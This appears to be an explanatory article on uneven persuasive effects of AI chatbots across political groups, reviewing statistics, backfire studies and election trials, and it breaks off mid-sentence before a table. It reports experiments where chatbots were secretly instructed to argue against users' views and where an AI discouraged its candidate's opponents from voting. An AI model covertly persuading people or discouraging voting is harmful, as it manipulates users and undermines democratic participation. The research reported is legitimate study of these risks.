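# Uneven persuasive effects of AI across political and demographic groups

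## What uneven persuasion means and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. In the past few years, political scientists and psychologists have tested whether talking with a chatbot can change what people think of a policy or a candidate, and have found that it can. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an American trial in which a short chat raised support for a presidential candidate by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the average political advertisement does.

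A figure like that is an average over everyone who took part, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot arguing the same case to a whole electorate would move young and old people, or Democrats and Republicans, equally far. An average effect of zero can even hide large gains in some groups and equally large losses in others, as *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) points out.

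### A small invented experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit a few hundred residents of a city that is about to vote on a rent cap, half of them 65 or older. A computer randomly assigns each person, with equal odds, to chat with an AI that argues for the cap or with the same AI about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for the cap from 0 to 100.

| | Average after gardening chat | Average after rent-cap chat | Effect |
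|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 65 and over | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Everyone | 45 | 53 | 8 |

The coin flip is random assignment. Because people are assigned by chance alone to hear the argument or not, the two groups are similar, on average, in income, party, temper and everything else. The difference between them afterwards, 8 points here, is therefore the argument's persuasive effect. The effects within each age group, 10 and 6 points, are subgroup effects. Age is a moderator, a trait with which the size of the effect varies. Uneven persuadability is the 4-point difference between the subgroup effects, provided it is real and not an accident of who signed up. The older residents were also 10 points less favorable to the cap at the start, but this is a difference in prior opinion rather than in how much the argument moved them.

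Real trials follow the same plan. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, were randomly assigned to talk with a persuader or chat about a non-political topic, and then rated the policy again. To compare trials that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions are spread. If the SD of opinion on the rent cap is 25 points, an effect of 8 points is 0.32 SD.

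### Three ways for influence to be uneven

AI could change one group's opinions more than another's in three ways. The groups may differ in persuadability, meaning that the same argument moves one further than the other. They may differ in exposure, with one group meeting the argument more often. Or they may receive different messages, either because a campaign tailors them or because a chatbot adapts its answers to the user. Measuring only how much each group's opinions changed can't distinguish between these explanations.

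One group's views can move further than another's because the groups heard different arguments, even if they are equally easy to persuade. In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. People who had opposed the payment moved 0.057 SD towards it, and people who had favoured it moved only 0.022 SD away. But the chatbot found openings to argue for the payment more often than against it, and its arguments against often began by conceding the benefits. When other participants had one open, sustained conversation on the subject, supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 SD versus 0.22 SD). Velez and colleagues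 made these comparisons after the fact, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Still, the covert result alone would probably have misled a reader about which group is easier to persuade.

The instructions given to an AI can create the same confusion. In the election trials in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the AI encouraged people who already supported its candidate to vote and discouraged everyone else from voting. Because the two camps received different messages about voting, a gap between them in intention to vote may reflect those messages as well as any difference in persuadability.

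Tailoring messages to different groups, which campaigns call microtargeting, helps only when the best argument for one group is not the best for another. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics of microtargeting dispute its premise that particular groups respond differently to the same input. Even if groups do respond differently, that alone does not make tailoring useful. Suppose an argument about fairness moves younger residents 10 points and older ones 6, while an argument about cost moves them 8 and 4. The groups differ in persuadability, but the fairness argument is the better choice for both, so a campaign gains nothing by sending them different messages.

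### Exposure times effect

An argument that nobody hears changes nobody's mind. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must first receive a message and only then can accept it. For a whole group this gives a simple product:

**influence on a group = share of the group exposed × average effect among those exposed**

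A group that is harder to persuade can still shift more overall if the AI reaches a larger share of its members. Suppose the rent-cap chatbot again moves the older residents it reaches by 6 points and the younger ones by 10, but it reaches half of older residents and only a fifth of younger ones. Average opinion then shifts by 0.5 × 6 = 3 points among all older residents and by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points among all younger residents.

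Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the effect among people who were exposed to the argument. In the covert experiment, the persuading chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 SD across everyone who received it, and it increased the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the shift by the rise in exposure, Velez and colleagues put the effect among those exposed at 0.068 SD. This assumes that the chatbot changed opinions only through those conversations. The open conversation, which participants had as a paid survey task, produced a shift of 0.36 SD. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the shortfall, and the rest arises because a passing remark in a chat about something else persuades much less than a sustained argument.

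The main reason for caution about using an effect from a paid experiment in the formula is that participants in most trials are volunteers who earn money for completing the conversation, which Chen and colleagues call forced exposure. They warn that these volunteers may be more persuadable than the typical American, or more willing to engage with a chatbot, and they saw signs of this when they compared the volunteers' transcripts with those of people recruited through social media advertisements. They also asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how large a video advertisement's effect would be in the real world, as a percentage of its effect in a survey. The median answer was 14%, with guesses from 1% to 60%. No comparable figure for chatbots is very reliable, and better models do not remove the problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*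 (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that recent chatbots persuade people more than campaign advertisements do, whereas the 2025 experiments had found the two roughly equal, but this comparison also measures the effect only on people who are already in the conversation.

The discount probably differs between groups, and so could change their ranking, because the people who encounter political arguments from a chatbot differ from those who do not. Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged, and engaged people tend to have the firmest opinions. Suppose 20% of a group would raise the subject themselves and would move 2 points, while the other 80% never would but would move 10 points if paid to sit through the argument. A paid trial would find an average effect of 8.4 points. Multiplying that by the 20% exposed gives 1.7 points of influence,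 but the true figure is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Exposure may not even out as AI spreads, either. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, with most people still taking in little political news.

### Why differences between groups are hard to pin down

Even in a well-run experiment, the estimated difference between two subgroup effects is much less precise than the estimated overall effect. Gelman (2023) explains the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The explanation relies on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new people.

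Let N people take part, half hearing the argument and half not, and let σ be the standard deviation of opinion within each group and condition. The average of n people has a variance of σ²/n, and when one average is subtracted from another their variances add up. The overall effect compares two averages of N/2 people each:

standard error = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The difference between two subgroup effects involves four averages, because each of the two groups has people who heard the argument and people who did not. With groups of equal size, each average rests on only N/4 people:

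standard error = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in effects between two equal-sized groups is twice that of the overall effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many people. If the difference is also half the size of the overall effect, its standard error must be halved again for it to stand out equally clearly. That requires another fourfold increase, or 16 times as many people in total.

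In the rent-cap experiment, with σ at 25 points and 306 participants, the overall effect of 8 points has a standard error of about 2.9. The experiment therefore has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, meaning one that would occur less than one time in twenty if the argument had no effect. The 4-point difference between age groups has a standard error of 5.7, so the experiment has only a 10% chance of detecting it. The factor of 16 depends on the size of the difference, as the table shows for the same average effect of 8 points.

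| Effect under 65 | Effect at 65 and over | Difference | Participants for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 4,900 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 1,225 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 306 |

A trial can therefore detect a group that does not move at all about as easily as it detects the overall effect. It is harder to detect a difference when both groups move but by different amounts, and these differences are often modest, according to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, a guide for psychologists. Differences are also harder to detect when one group is small. If older residents were a tenth of the sample, the standard error of the difference would be 3.3 times that of the overall effect instead of twice, and the factor of 16 would become 44.

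A trial that is too small can miss real group differences and, worse, exaggerate the ones it finds. With 306 people, a true difference of 4 points reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate, so the significant estimates would average about 14 points. Gelman's general figure for this exaggeration is more than threefold. Journals and newspapers that pick out significant group differences from small trials will mostly be reporting inflated estimates.

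Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes another common mistake, which is concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. In the rent-cap example, each age group's effect has a standard error of about 4 points. The younger group's 10-point effect would typically count as significant and the older group's 6-point effect would not, so a careless writer would conclude that AI persuades the young but not the old. But both groups moved, and the 4-point difference between their effects could be due to chance.

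The opposite error is to treat "no significant difference" as proof of equality. In the covert experiment, people who trusted the platform moved 0.060 SD, nearly three times as much as people who did not (0.021 SD). Even with more than 2,500 people in the analysis, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance.

### Many tests, and scales that run out

Researchers usually test more than one trait. If they test 14 traits, none of which matters, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, when the tests are independent. Corrections for multiple testing therefore require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders varied with any of 14 traits, and only prior opinion and knowledge of the issue survived correction. They also compared 318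 estimates for individual human persuaders with the AI's average. Three were nominally ahead of the AI, but about 16 would be expected by chance, so those three are not evidence that anyone beat it.

Differences between subgroups can lose statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments that raised or lowered the amount of partisan hostility in people's feeds. None of the traits the researchers had named in advance as moderators remained significant after correction. In the published reviews of the election trials in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee objected to more than forty uncorrected models, to exploratory subgroup results that the manuscript treated as confirmed, and to a group of strong opponents that contained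 just 99 people. The supplement that Lin and colleagues later published gives both corrected and uncorrected values.

The scale itself can also create an apparent difference. Someone who already rates a policy at 100 cannot go higher, however good the argument. This ceiling effect appeared in the American election trial, where at least half of Trump's supporters initially rated their likelihood of voting at 100. Lin and colleagues compared supporters who had talked to the pro-Trump AI with supporters who had talked to the pro-Harris AI. The gap in voting likelihood was 4.0 points among those who started below 100 and 0.8 among those who started at 100. For Harris supporters, the corresponding figures were 5.2 and 0.5. These smaller gaps do not establish that committed voters resist persuasion, since many of them could not raise their rating.

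Yes-or-no questions create a related problem, even when no one is at the limit. Fu and Slough (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, start from survey data in which 82% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favour more regulation of greenhouse gases. They simulate an argument that shifts everyone's underlying attitude by the same amount. A party difference still appears because more people in one party are close to the line between no and yes. As a rough illustration, if an argument triples the odds of support in both parties, support rises by 11 percentage points among Democrats (from 82% to 93%) and by 27 among Republicans (from 38% to 65%).

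Regression to the mean is harder to see. Answers on a 0 to 100 scale contain noise, so a person who gives an unusually low answer will tend to give a higher one next time, even without persuasion. Extreme high answers drift down for the same reason. In the Canadian trial, supporters of Mark Carney talked to a pro-Carney AI. Their stated likelihood of voting rose 5.4 points if it began below 100 and fell 1.2 points if it began at 100. Noise would produce the same pattern, so these changes don't show that the AI motivated hesitant supporters or annoyed committed ones. The randomised estimate for all Carney supporters was 0.45 points, indistinguishable from zero. Before-and-after changes in people sorted by their starting score mean little without a control group sorted the same way.

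### A moderator is not a cause

Even if a trial is large enough, corrects for multiple tests and uses a scale with room at both ends, finding that older people were persuaded less does not show that age is the reason. The trial randomly assigns who hears the argument, but it cannot randomly assign age. Older residents may also own their homes, follow local news more closely or have less practice with chatbots, and any of these could explain the difference. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, illustrates the point with an imaginary programme that trains civil servants and works best in towns that employ many of them. An official can use that finding to decide where to send the trainers, but not to conclude that hiring more civil servants would make the training work better, because well-staffed towns differ from other towns in many ways.

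Political scientists often overlook this distinction. Fu and Slough reviewed the 2021 volumes of three leading journals and found subgroup effects in 56% of the quantitative articles. Of those articles, 82% treated the subgroup effects as evidence of how or why an effect arises.

If people who trust AI change their views more after talking to it, a campaign can use that to choose its audience, and a regulator can use it to guess who is most at risk. But this wouldn't show that a course teaching people to distrust chatbots would make them harder to persuade. Testing that requires an experiment that randomly varies what people believe about the AI before it starts to argue.

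## Experiments before chatbots, and whether arguments backfire

Long before chatbots, many researchers expected political arguments to persuade people who were undecided or already sympathetic, but to leave committed opponents unmoved or even more opposed. The hardening of opposition, called the backfire effect, became one of the best-known ideas in the study of public opinion. But larger experiments have mostly found that arguments move supporters and opponents in the same direction.

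### Why theory predicted large group differences

Motivated reasoning is the habit of handling information in ways that protect existing beliefs. People rate arguments for their own side as stronger, look harder for flaws in opposing arguments, and seek out sources they agree with. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces much of the research to a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Afterward, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they held their original views more strongly.

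An argument backfires when it moves people further from its conclusion, rather than just failing to persuade them. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, attribute this to counter-arguing. People who meet an unwelcome claim look for replies to it, and if they search hard, they may end up with more points in favor of their own view than they had at the start. If that is right, arguments should be most likely to backfire on people with firm views.

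John Zaller's account, in which a person must receive a message before accepting it, predicts differences by political awareness. Highly aware people follow the news, so most messages reach them, but they also know enough to reject the ones that conflict with their views. Unaware people would accept a good deal but hear very little. With invented numbers:

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of changing their view |
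|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The middle group moves most in everyday life, but in a paid experiment, where everyone receives the message, the low-awareness group would move most, at 80%. A survey experiment could therefore identify the least informed people as the most persuadable even if campaigns rarely change their minds.

A different approach treats people as learning by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence:

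**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a supporter of a rent cap thinks there is an 80% chance that the cap would lower rents, and an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance. Evidence with a ratio of 2 takes the supporter to 89% and the opponent to 33%. They still disagree, but both now think the claim is more likely. Backfire is also consistent with Bayes' rule. An opponent who thinks the source publishes such evidence mainly when the claim is false will use a ratio below 1 and become more doubtful of the claim. Guess and Coppock point out that the main theories are all compatible with both backfire and its absence, so only experiments could show how common it is.

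### The weapons of mass destruction experiment

Nyhan and Reifler ran their experiments online with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who took part for course credit. In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. A randomly chosen group read a version that also reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the war began. All the students then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

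Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the plain story agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. The doubling among conservatives made the study famous, but the study included only 33 of them. In a group that small, a 32-point difference has a standard error of about 17 points, so on the percentages alone the true effect could be anything from roughly zero to a rise of more than 60 points. The published test, which used the full agreement scale and a finer measure of ideology, did reach statistical significance.

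In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with 197 students and simpler wording, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggested that Iraq had become less important to conservatives, that the Bush administration had stopped using the weapons to justify the war, or that the new wording had made a difference. The same students also read about two other issues. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives. Of those who read it, 67% agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The other correction addressed the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, which the researchers expected liberals to believe. It reduced belief among centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals.

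The paper concluded that corrections can sometimes increase misperceptions, but news coverage went much further. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, quotes an ABC News summary saying that people ignore or twist any facts that contradict their beliefs.

### Larger tests on more issues

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested how many issues would produce the effect. Poynter (2016) described an early version of their study, in which 8,100 people read corrections to politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. The finished study covered 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, report that none of the 52 triggered a backfire, although Wood and Porter had deliberately picked issues on which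 ideology should matter.

People in these experiments responded unevenly. According to an account of the study quoted in Collins's *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, participants changed their views more when a correction suited their politics than when it did not. The theory of motivated reasoning may therefore be right that politics affects how much a correction changes people's views, but wrong that unwelcome corrections backfire. In a summary of the study, Flynn and Li suggest that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing with a correction. *Processing political misinformation* describes two further experiments, on political misinformation and support for Donald Trump, that also found no backfire.

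Corrections address facts, but most campaigning tries to change opinions. Guess and Coppock tested both in three experiments. They asked people for their views, then invited them back, randomly assigned them to see different evidence, and asked again.

In June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, researchers showed a national sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented academic study of gun laws. The graphs had little effect on views of specific policies. On a general question about stricter laws, evidence against gun control reduced support by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured such laws and by about 3 among people who had opposed them. Only the first reduction was statistically significant.

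In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, watched two short videos about the minimum wage. The table compares people who saw two videos from the same side with people who saw one from each side.

| | Opponents of a higher wage | Moderates | Supporters of a higher wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred wage after two videos for a rise | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
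| Preferred wage after two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |
| Support for a rise (1 to 7) after two videos for | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Support for a rise (1 to 7) after two videos against | −0.13 | −0.66 | −0.48 |

Every group's views moved in the direction the videos argued, but by different amounts. Which group looks most persuadable depends on the question. The videos in favour of a rise moved opponents least in dollars but most on the seven-point scale, where supporters already averaged 6.3 and had little room to go higher. Some of the differences are hard to attribute to chance. For example, the videos against a rise cut supporters' preferred wage by a dollar more than opponents', a difference more than twice its standard error.

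The third experiment updated the 1979 study of the death penalty, with 686 people and invented research reports. Guess and Coppock compared people shown two reports that the penalty deters crime with people shown two reports that it increases crime. Supporters and opponents of the penalty learned about the same amount. On both sides, belief in deterrence differed by about one point on a seven-point scale, depending on which reports people read. Support for the penalty itself differed by 0.68 points among supporters, about three times the 0.23 points among opponents.

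Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 subgroup estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant.

### Individuals, groups and feelings about the source

An argument can backfire on some opponents even if opponents move towards it on average. If 80 out of 100 people move 10 points towards an argument and the other 20 move 10 points away, the average is still a gain of 6 points. Researchers also can't directly observe backfire in an individual, because they can't observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the argument.

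Backfire can be tested for indirectly, because opinions should spread out if some people move towards an argument and others move away. Guess and Coppock found little sign of this in the death penalty experiment. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions were more spread out in one of the groups that saw a video from each side, but this also happens when everyone moves in the right direction by different amounts. Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to predict each person's response from traits such as party and ideology. In the published article, 93% of people had a positive predicted response to favourable evidence. In reruns described in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the share was between 97.7% and 99.6%. These predictions would miss a minority who react badly for a reason that nobody measured.

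People can also accept a claim and think less of whoever made it. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter to study a correction of a statement Trump made about crime, and beliefs became more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), Trump's supporters nevertheless tended to rate the article containing the correction as less accurate, and they liked Trump no less than before. Researchers would have missed one of these effects if they had measured only beliefs about crime or only trust in the article.

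### A month of tweets from the other side

The best-known evidence against this reassuring picture comes from a Twitter experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposite side. Participants answered ten policy questions before and after, and the researchers used the answers to score each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

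Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who did not. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the two shifts differ by 0.10 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. That is just short of the usual threshold for significance, so these results don't establish that the offer backfired among Republicans but not among Democrats.

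Bail and colleagues also report bigger shifts among Republicans who paid closer attention, up to 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every question about the tweets. These estimates are calculated by attributing the whole overall effect to a smaller and smaller share of participants, so the pattern does not prove that more exposure caused more backfire. The 0.60 figure is right only if Republicans who followed the account less attentively did not react at all, which is hard to believe.

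The results probably differed from those of the survey experiments because participants saw a month of posts from the other party's leading figures rather than a case for a particular policy. Those figures tend to hold more extreme views than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to political elites, to politics in general, or to the women and members of ethnic minorities whose posts the liberal account shared. The experiment may therefore have measured a response to political opponents more than to their arguments. Guess and Coppock had similarly speculated that evidence might drive people apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other.

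### Unreliable questions and shifting subgroups

By 2020 a few studies had reported backfire effects, but in different groups. One found them among Republicans with a strong interest in politics who read about climate change, and another among well-informed admirers of the politician Sarah Palin. The most persistent case concerned vaccines. Two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and others found that correcting myths lowered the intention to vaccinate among people already wary of vaccines. A later study using identical methods found no such effect, according to Swire-Thompson and colleagues.

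They argue that many backfires are measurement errors. In their review, 81% of backfires came from measures that used a single question, and one answer is an imprecise measure of what someone believes. Backfires appeared in 37% of single-question measures, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Noise would produce this pattern, but the two sets of studies covered different topics, so the number of questions may not explain the whole gap.

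Regression to the mean can also look like backfire, because people who barely believe a myth may appear to believe it slightly more when asked again. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment with 315 adults in which people with the most favourable views of vaccines seemed to become less favourable, a change the experiment's researchers attributed to regression. Regression can't explain the 2005 weapons result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked about the weapons only once and compared students who had read the correction with students who had not. Chance differences between those two tiny groups are a more likely explanation.

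Reviews of this literature also need to be checked against the original papers. Swire-Thompson and colleagues write that the weapons correction backfired again in 2006 among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but the original paper reports no statistically significant effect in that group, which contained eight people to the right of centre.

Later experiments with better measures have also failed to find backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a repeat of an earlier vaccine experiment. The repeat used several questions per topic and a baseline survey, and it did not reproduce the backfire. Adverse effects still occur, but usually in response to something other than an argument. In *Descriptive norms can "backfire" in hyper-polarized contexts*, the message that backfired was about what other people do, and it involved Trump. Short videos that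 teach viewers to spot manipulation made some people in 12 European countries more willing to share certain manipulative posts, though *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* describes such effects as typically small and dependent on context.

### Fifty-nine advertising experiments

Even if backfire is rare, persuasion might affect one group much more than another. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned one or two thousand people to watch either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. In total, they ran 59 experiments on 49 political advertisements, with 34,000 participants.

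Coppock and colleagues found that, on average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects did not differ clearly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between people in closely fought states and people elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that the small averages concealed large, opposite effects in different groups, as many political scientists had suspected.

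Their results don't prove that the parties are equally persuadable. In one of their models, advertisements moved Democrats 0.02 points more than Republicans, with a standard error of 0.04, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.09. That is tiny on a five-point scale but larger than the average effect. The data rule out a large effect on either party, but one party could still move twice as far as the other.

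The series also shows how a false belief in large group differences could arise. A handful of the 59 estimates were large enough to be statistically significant, some of them in the wrong direction. If journals had published only those, Coppock and colleagues think theorists might have attributed the results to the content of the advertisement or the timing. But taken together, the 59 estimates varied about as much as would be expected by chance.

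### Why disagreement survives persuasion

This pattern, in which an argument moves different groups in the same direction by roughly similar amounts, is called parallel persuasion. It shifts opinion in every group but leaves the gap between them about the same, so it can look like failure. If support for a policy is 70% in one party and 30% in the other, and an argument adds 5 points to each, the parties end at 75% and 35%, still 40 points apart. The policy has still gained support in both parties, which may be enough to win a vote.

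In the minimum wage experiment, among people who saw one video from each side, opponents of a higher wage wanted about $6.89 an hour and supporters about $11.99. Two videos in favour of a rise increased both figures, but the supporters' figure rose more, so the gap widened from about $5.10 to about $5.90. The videos moved opponents towards a higher wage, although the wider gap alone could suggest that they had pushed opponents away.

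Equally persuadable groups will also move apart in their views if they hear different arguments. In the invented example, if the first party hears only a 5-point argument for the policy and the second hears only a 5-point argument against it, support will be 75 in the first and 25 in the second, even though neither party resisted the argument it heard.

Nyhan now gives a similar explanation for why political myths survive. In a review of the decade since the 2010 paper, he describes backfire effects as extremely rare in practice and notes that they appeared in only two of the five original experiments. (The fifth, on the war in Afghanistan, appears only in a footnote.) He thinks myths last because corrections seldom reach the people who believe them, the effects of corrections fade, and politicians keep repeating the claims to their own supporters. Of the Americans who read an article on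 an untrustworthy website that fact-checkers had disputed in the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

### Objections to parallel persuasion

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, whose participants earn money or course credit for reading things they might otherwise skip. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Guess and Coppock reply that researchers who gave participants hints about the expected result have found surprisingly little sign of this, and that their own gun control experiment used a national sample instead of volunteers from Mechanical Turk. But they accept that many people, given the choice, will watch entertainment and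 avoid all political news. Effects that are parallel across groups in a survey could therefore be very unequal outside it if some groups avoid politics more than others.

The effects measured are also mostly immediate. Guess and Coppock surveyed participants in the minimum wage and death penalty experiments again at least ten days later and found that the effects had shrunk but not disappeared. Ten days is a short time in politics, and effects that are equal across groups on the first day may not stay equal. One party's supporters might return to their old view sooner because their leaders keep repeating it, and a single survey would miss this.

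The most serious weakness is statistical power. The death penalty experiment had 287 supporters and 395 opponents, spread over six versions of the evidence, which is enough to detect a large backfire but not a modest difference in persuadability. Repeating one design many times, as Coppock and colleagues did, increases power, but both parties moved so little that even a sample of 34,000 people was too small to determine whether one moved somewhat more than the other. Coppock and colleagues rightly point out that earlier claims of large differences often came from comparing studies that used different messages, samples and questions, and that journals favor findings of difference over findings of similarity. Overall, there is good evidence against large differences between parties but only weak evidence that they are exactly equal, and the death penalty experiment gives some reason to doubt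 that they are.

All of these experiments used fixed messages. People may resist persuasion by thinking of objections, which a chatbot, unlike a video, can answer. Its answers might win over opponents who would dismiss an advertisement, or might lead them to defend their position more firmly. Velez and colleagues studied open conversations about basic income in which the AI argued against each person's view. On average, both supporters and opponents moved towards the AI's side.

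## Chatbot experiments compared by party and prior opinion

The most detailed evidence on whether chatbots persuade one party's supporters more than another's comes from four experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Three took place during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the fourth concerned a ballot measure in Massachusetts. In all three elections, people who opposed the candidate the AI promoted changed their preference more than people who already supported that candidate. This does not fit well with the theory of motivated reasoning, which predicts that opponents will resist most, but some of the difference comes from the rating scales and the researchers' instructions to the AI.

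### How the election trials worked

In late August and early September 2024, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans (1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents) through two online survey platforms. Participants rated their preference between Harris and Trump from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), and their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half picked the personal quality they most wanted in a president. Everyone wrote a few lines explaining their choice.

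Each person exchanged three rounds of messages, over about eight minutes, with an AI randomly assigned to argue for either Harris or Trump. The AI could search the web and had the person's ratings, chosen topic and written comments. Its instructions were to be polite, positive and fact-based.

Afterwards, the people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris AI. The trial had no group that chatted about a neutral topic, so this gap combines the effects of both AIs. If the two were equally persuasive, each moved the average person about 1.4 points. The gap was 3.8 points for conversations about policy and about 2 points for conversations about character.

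The Canadian and Polish trials took place before those countries' 2025 elections, and all participants discussed a policy issue. The 1,530 Canadians heard arguments for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. The 2,118 Poles heard arguments for Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or the conservative Karol Nawrocki. Under the standard instructions, the gap between the two AIs was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, more than three times the American figure.

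Lin and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Americans already knew a lot about Trump and somewhat less about Harris. Canada and Poland have more than two main parties, so voters there may be less attached to any one party. The American AI also had an extra task, described below, that may have muddled its message. The trials can't separate these explanations because the countries differed in all of these ways at once.

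### Opponents changed their preference, and some supporters became likelier to vote

Participants who initially opposed the candidate the AI argued for (out-party) shifted their candidate preference more than those who already supported that candidate (in-party). In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers point to a ceiling effect, because most in-party participants began at or very near the end of the scale.

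In the regression results for the American candidates, the gap between the two AIs was about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average, and about 2.1 points among people one standard deviation to the Harris side. Since committed supporters had so little room to move towards their own candidate, the larger gap is probably mostly Trump supporters moving towards Harris, and the smaller one mostly Harris supporters moving towards Trump.

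Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points after they talked to the pro-Trump AI, and Harris supporters' rose by 2.4 points after they talked to the pro-Harris AI. Neither AI changed the stated likelihood among its candidate's opponents by as much as half a point.

The American AI, however, was instructed to encourage only its candidate's supporters to vote, which may partly explain the larger rise among them. It gave opponents reasons not to vote: that voting takes time and a single vote won't change the result, that abstaining can be a form of protest, or that not voting may be more responsible for people who feel torn or poorly informed. Even so, opponents did not become less likely to vote.

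Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, pointed out that these instructions could produce a mixed message. An AI might spend half its reply telling a Harris supporter why Trump would be the better president and the other half explaining why voting is pointless. Lin and colleagues dropped the discouragement in Canada and Poland, where the AI encouraged supporters to vote and did not mention turnout to opponents. The table compares supporters who talked to the AI on their own side with those who talked to the AI on the other side, under the standard instructions.

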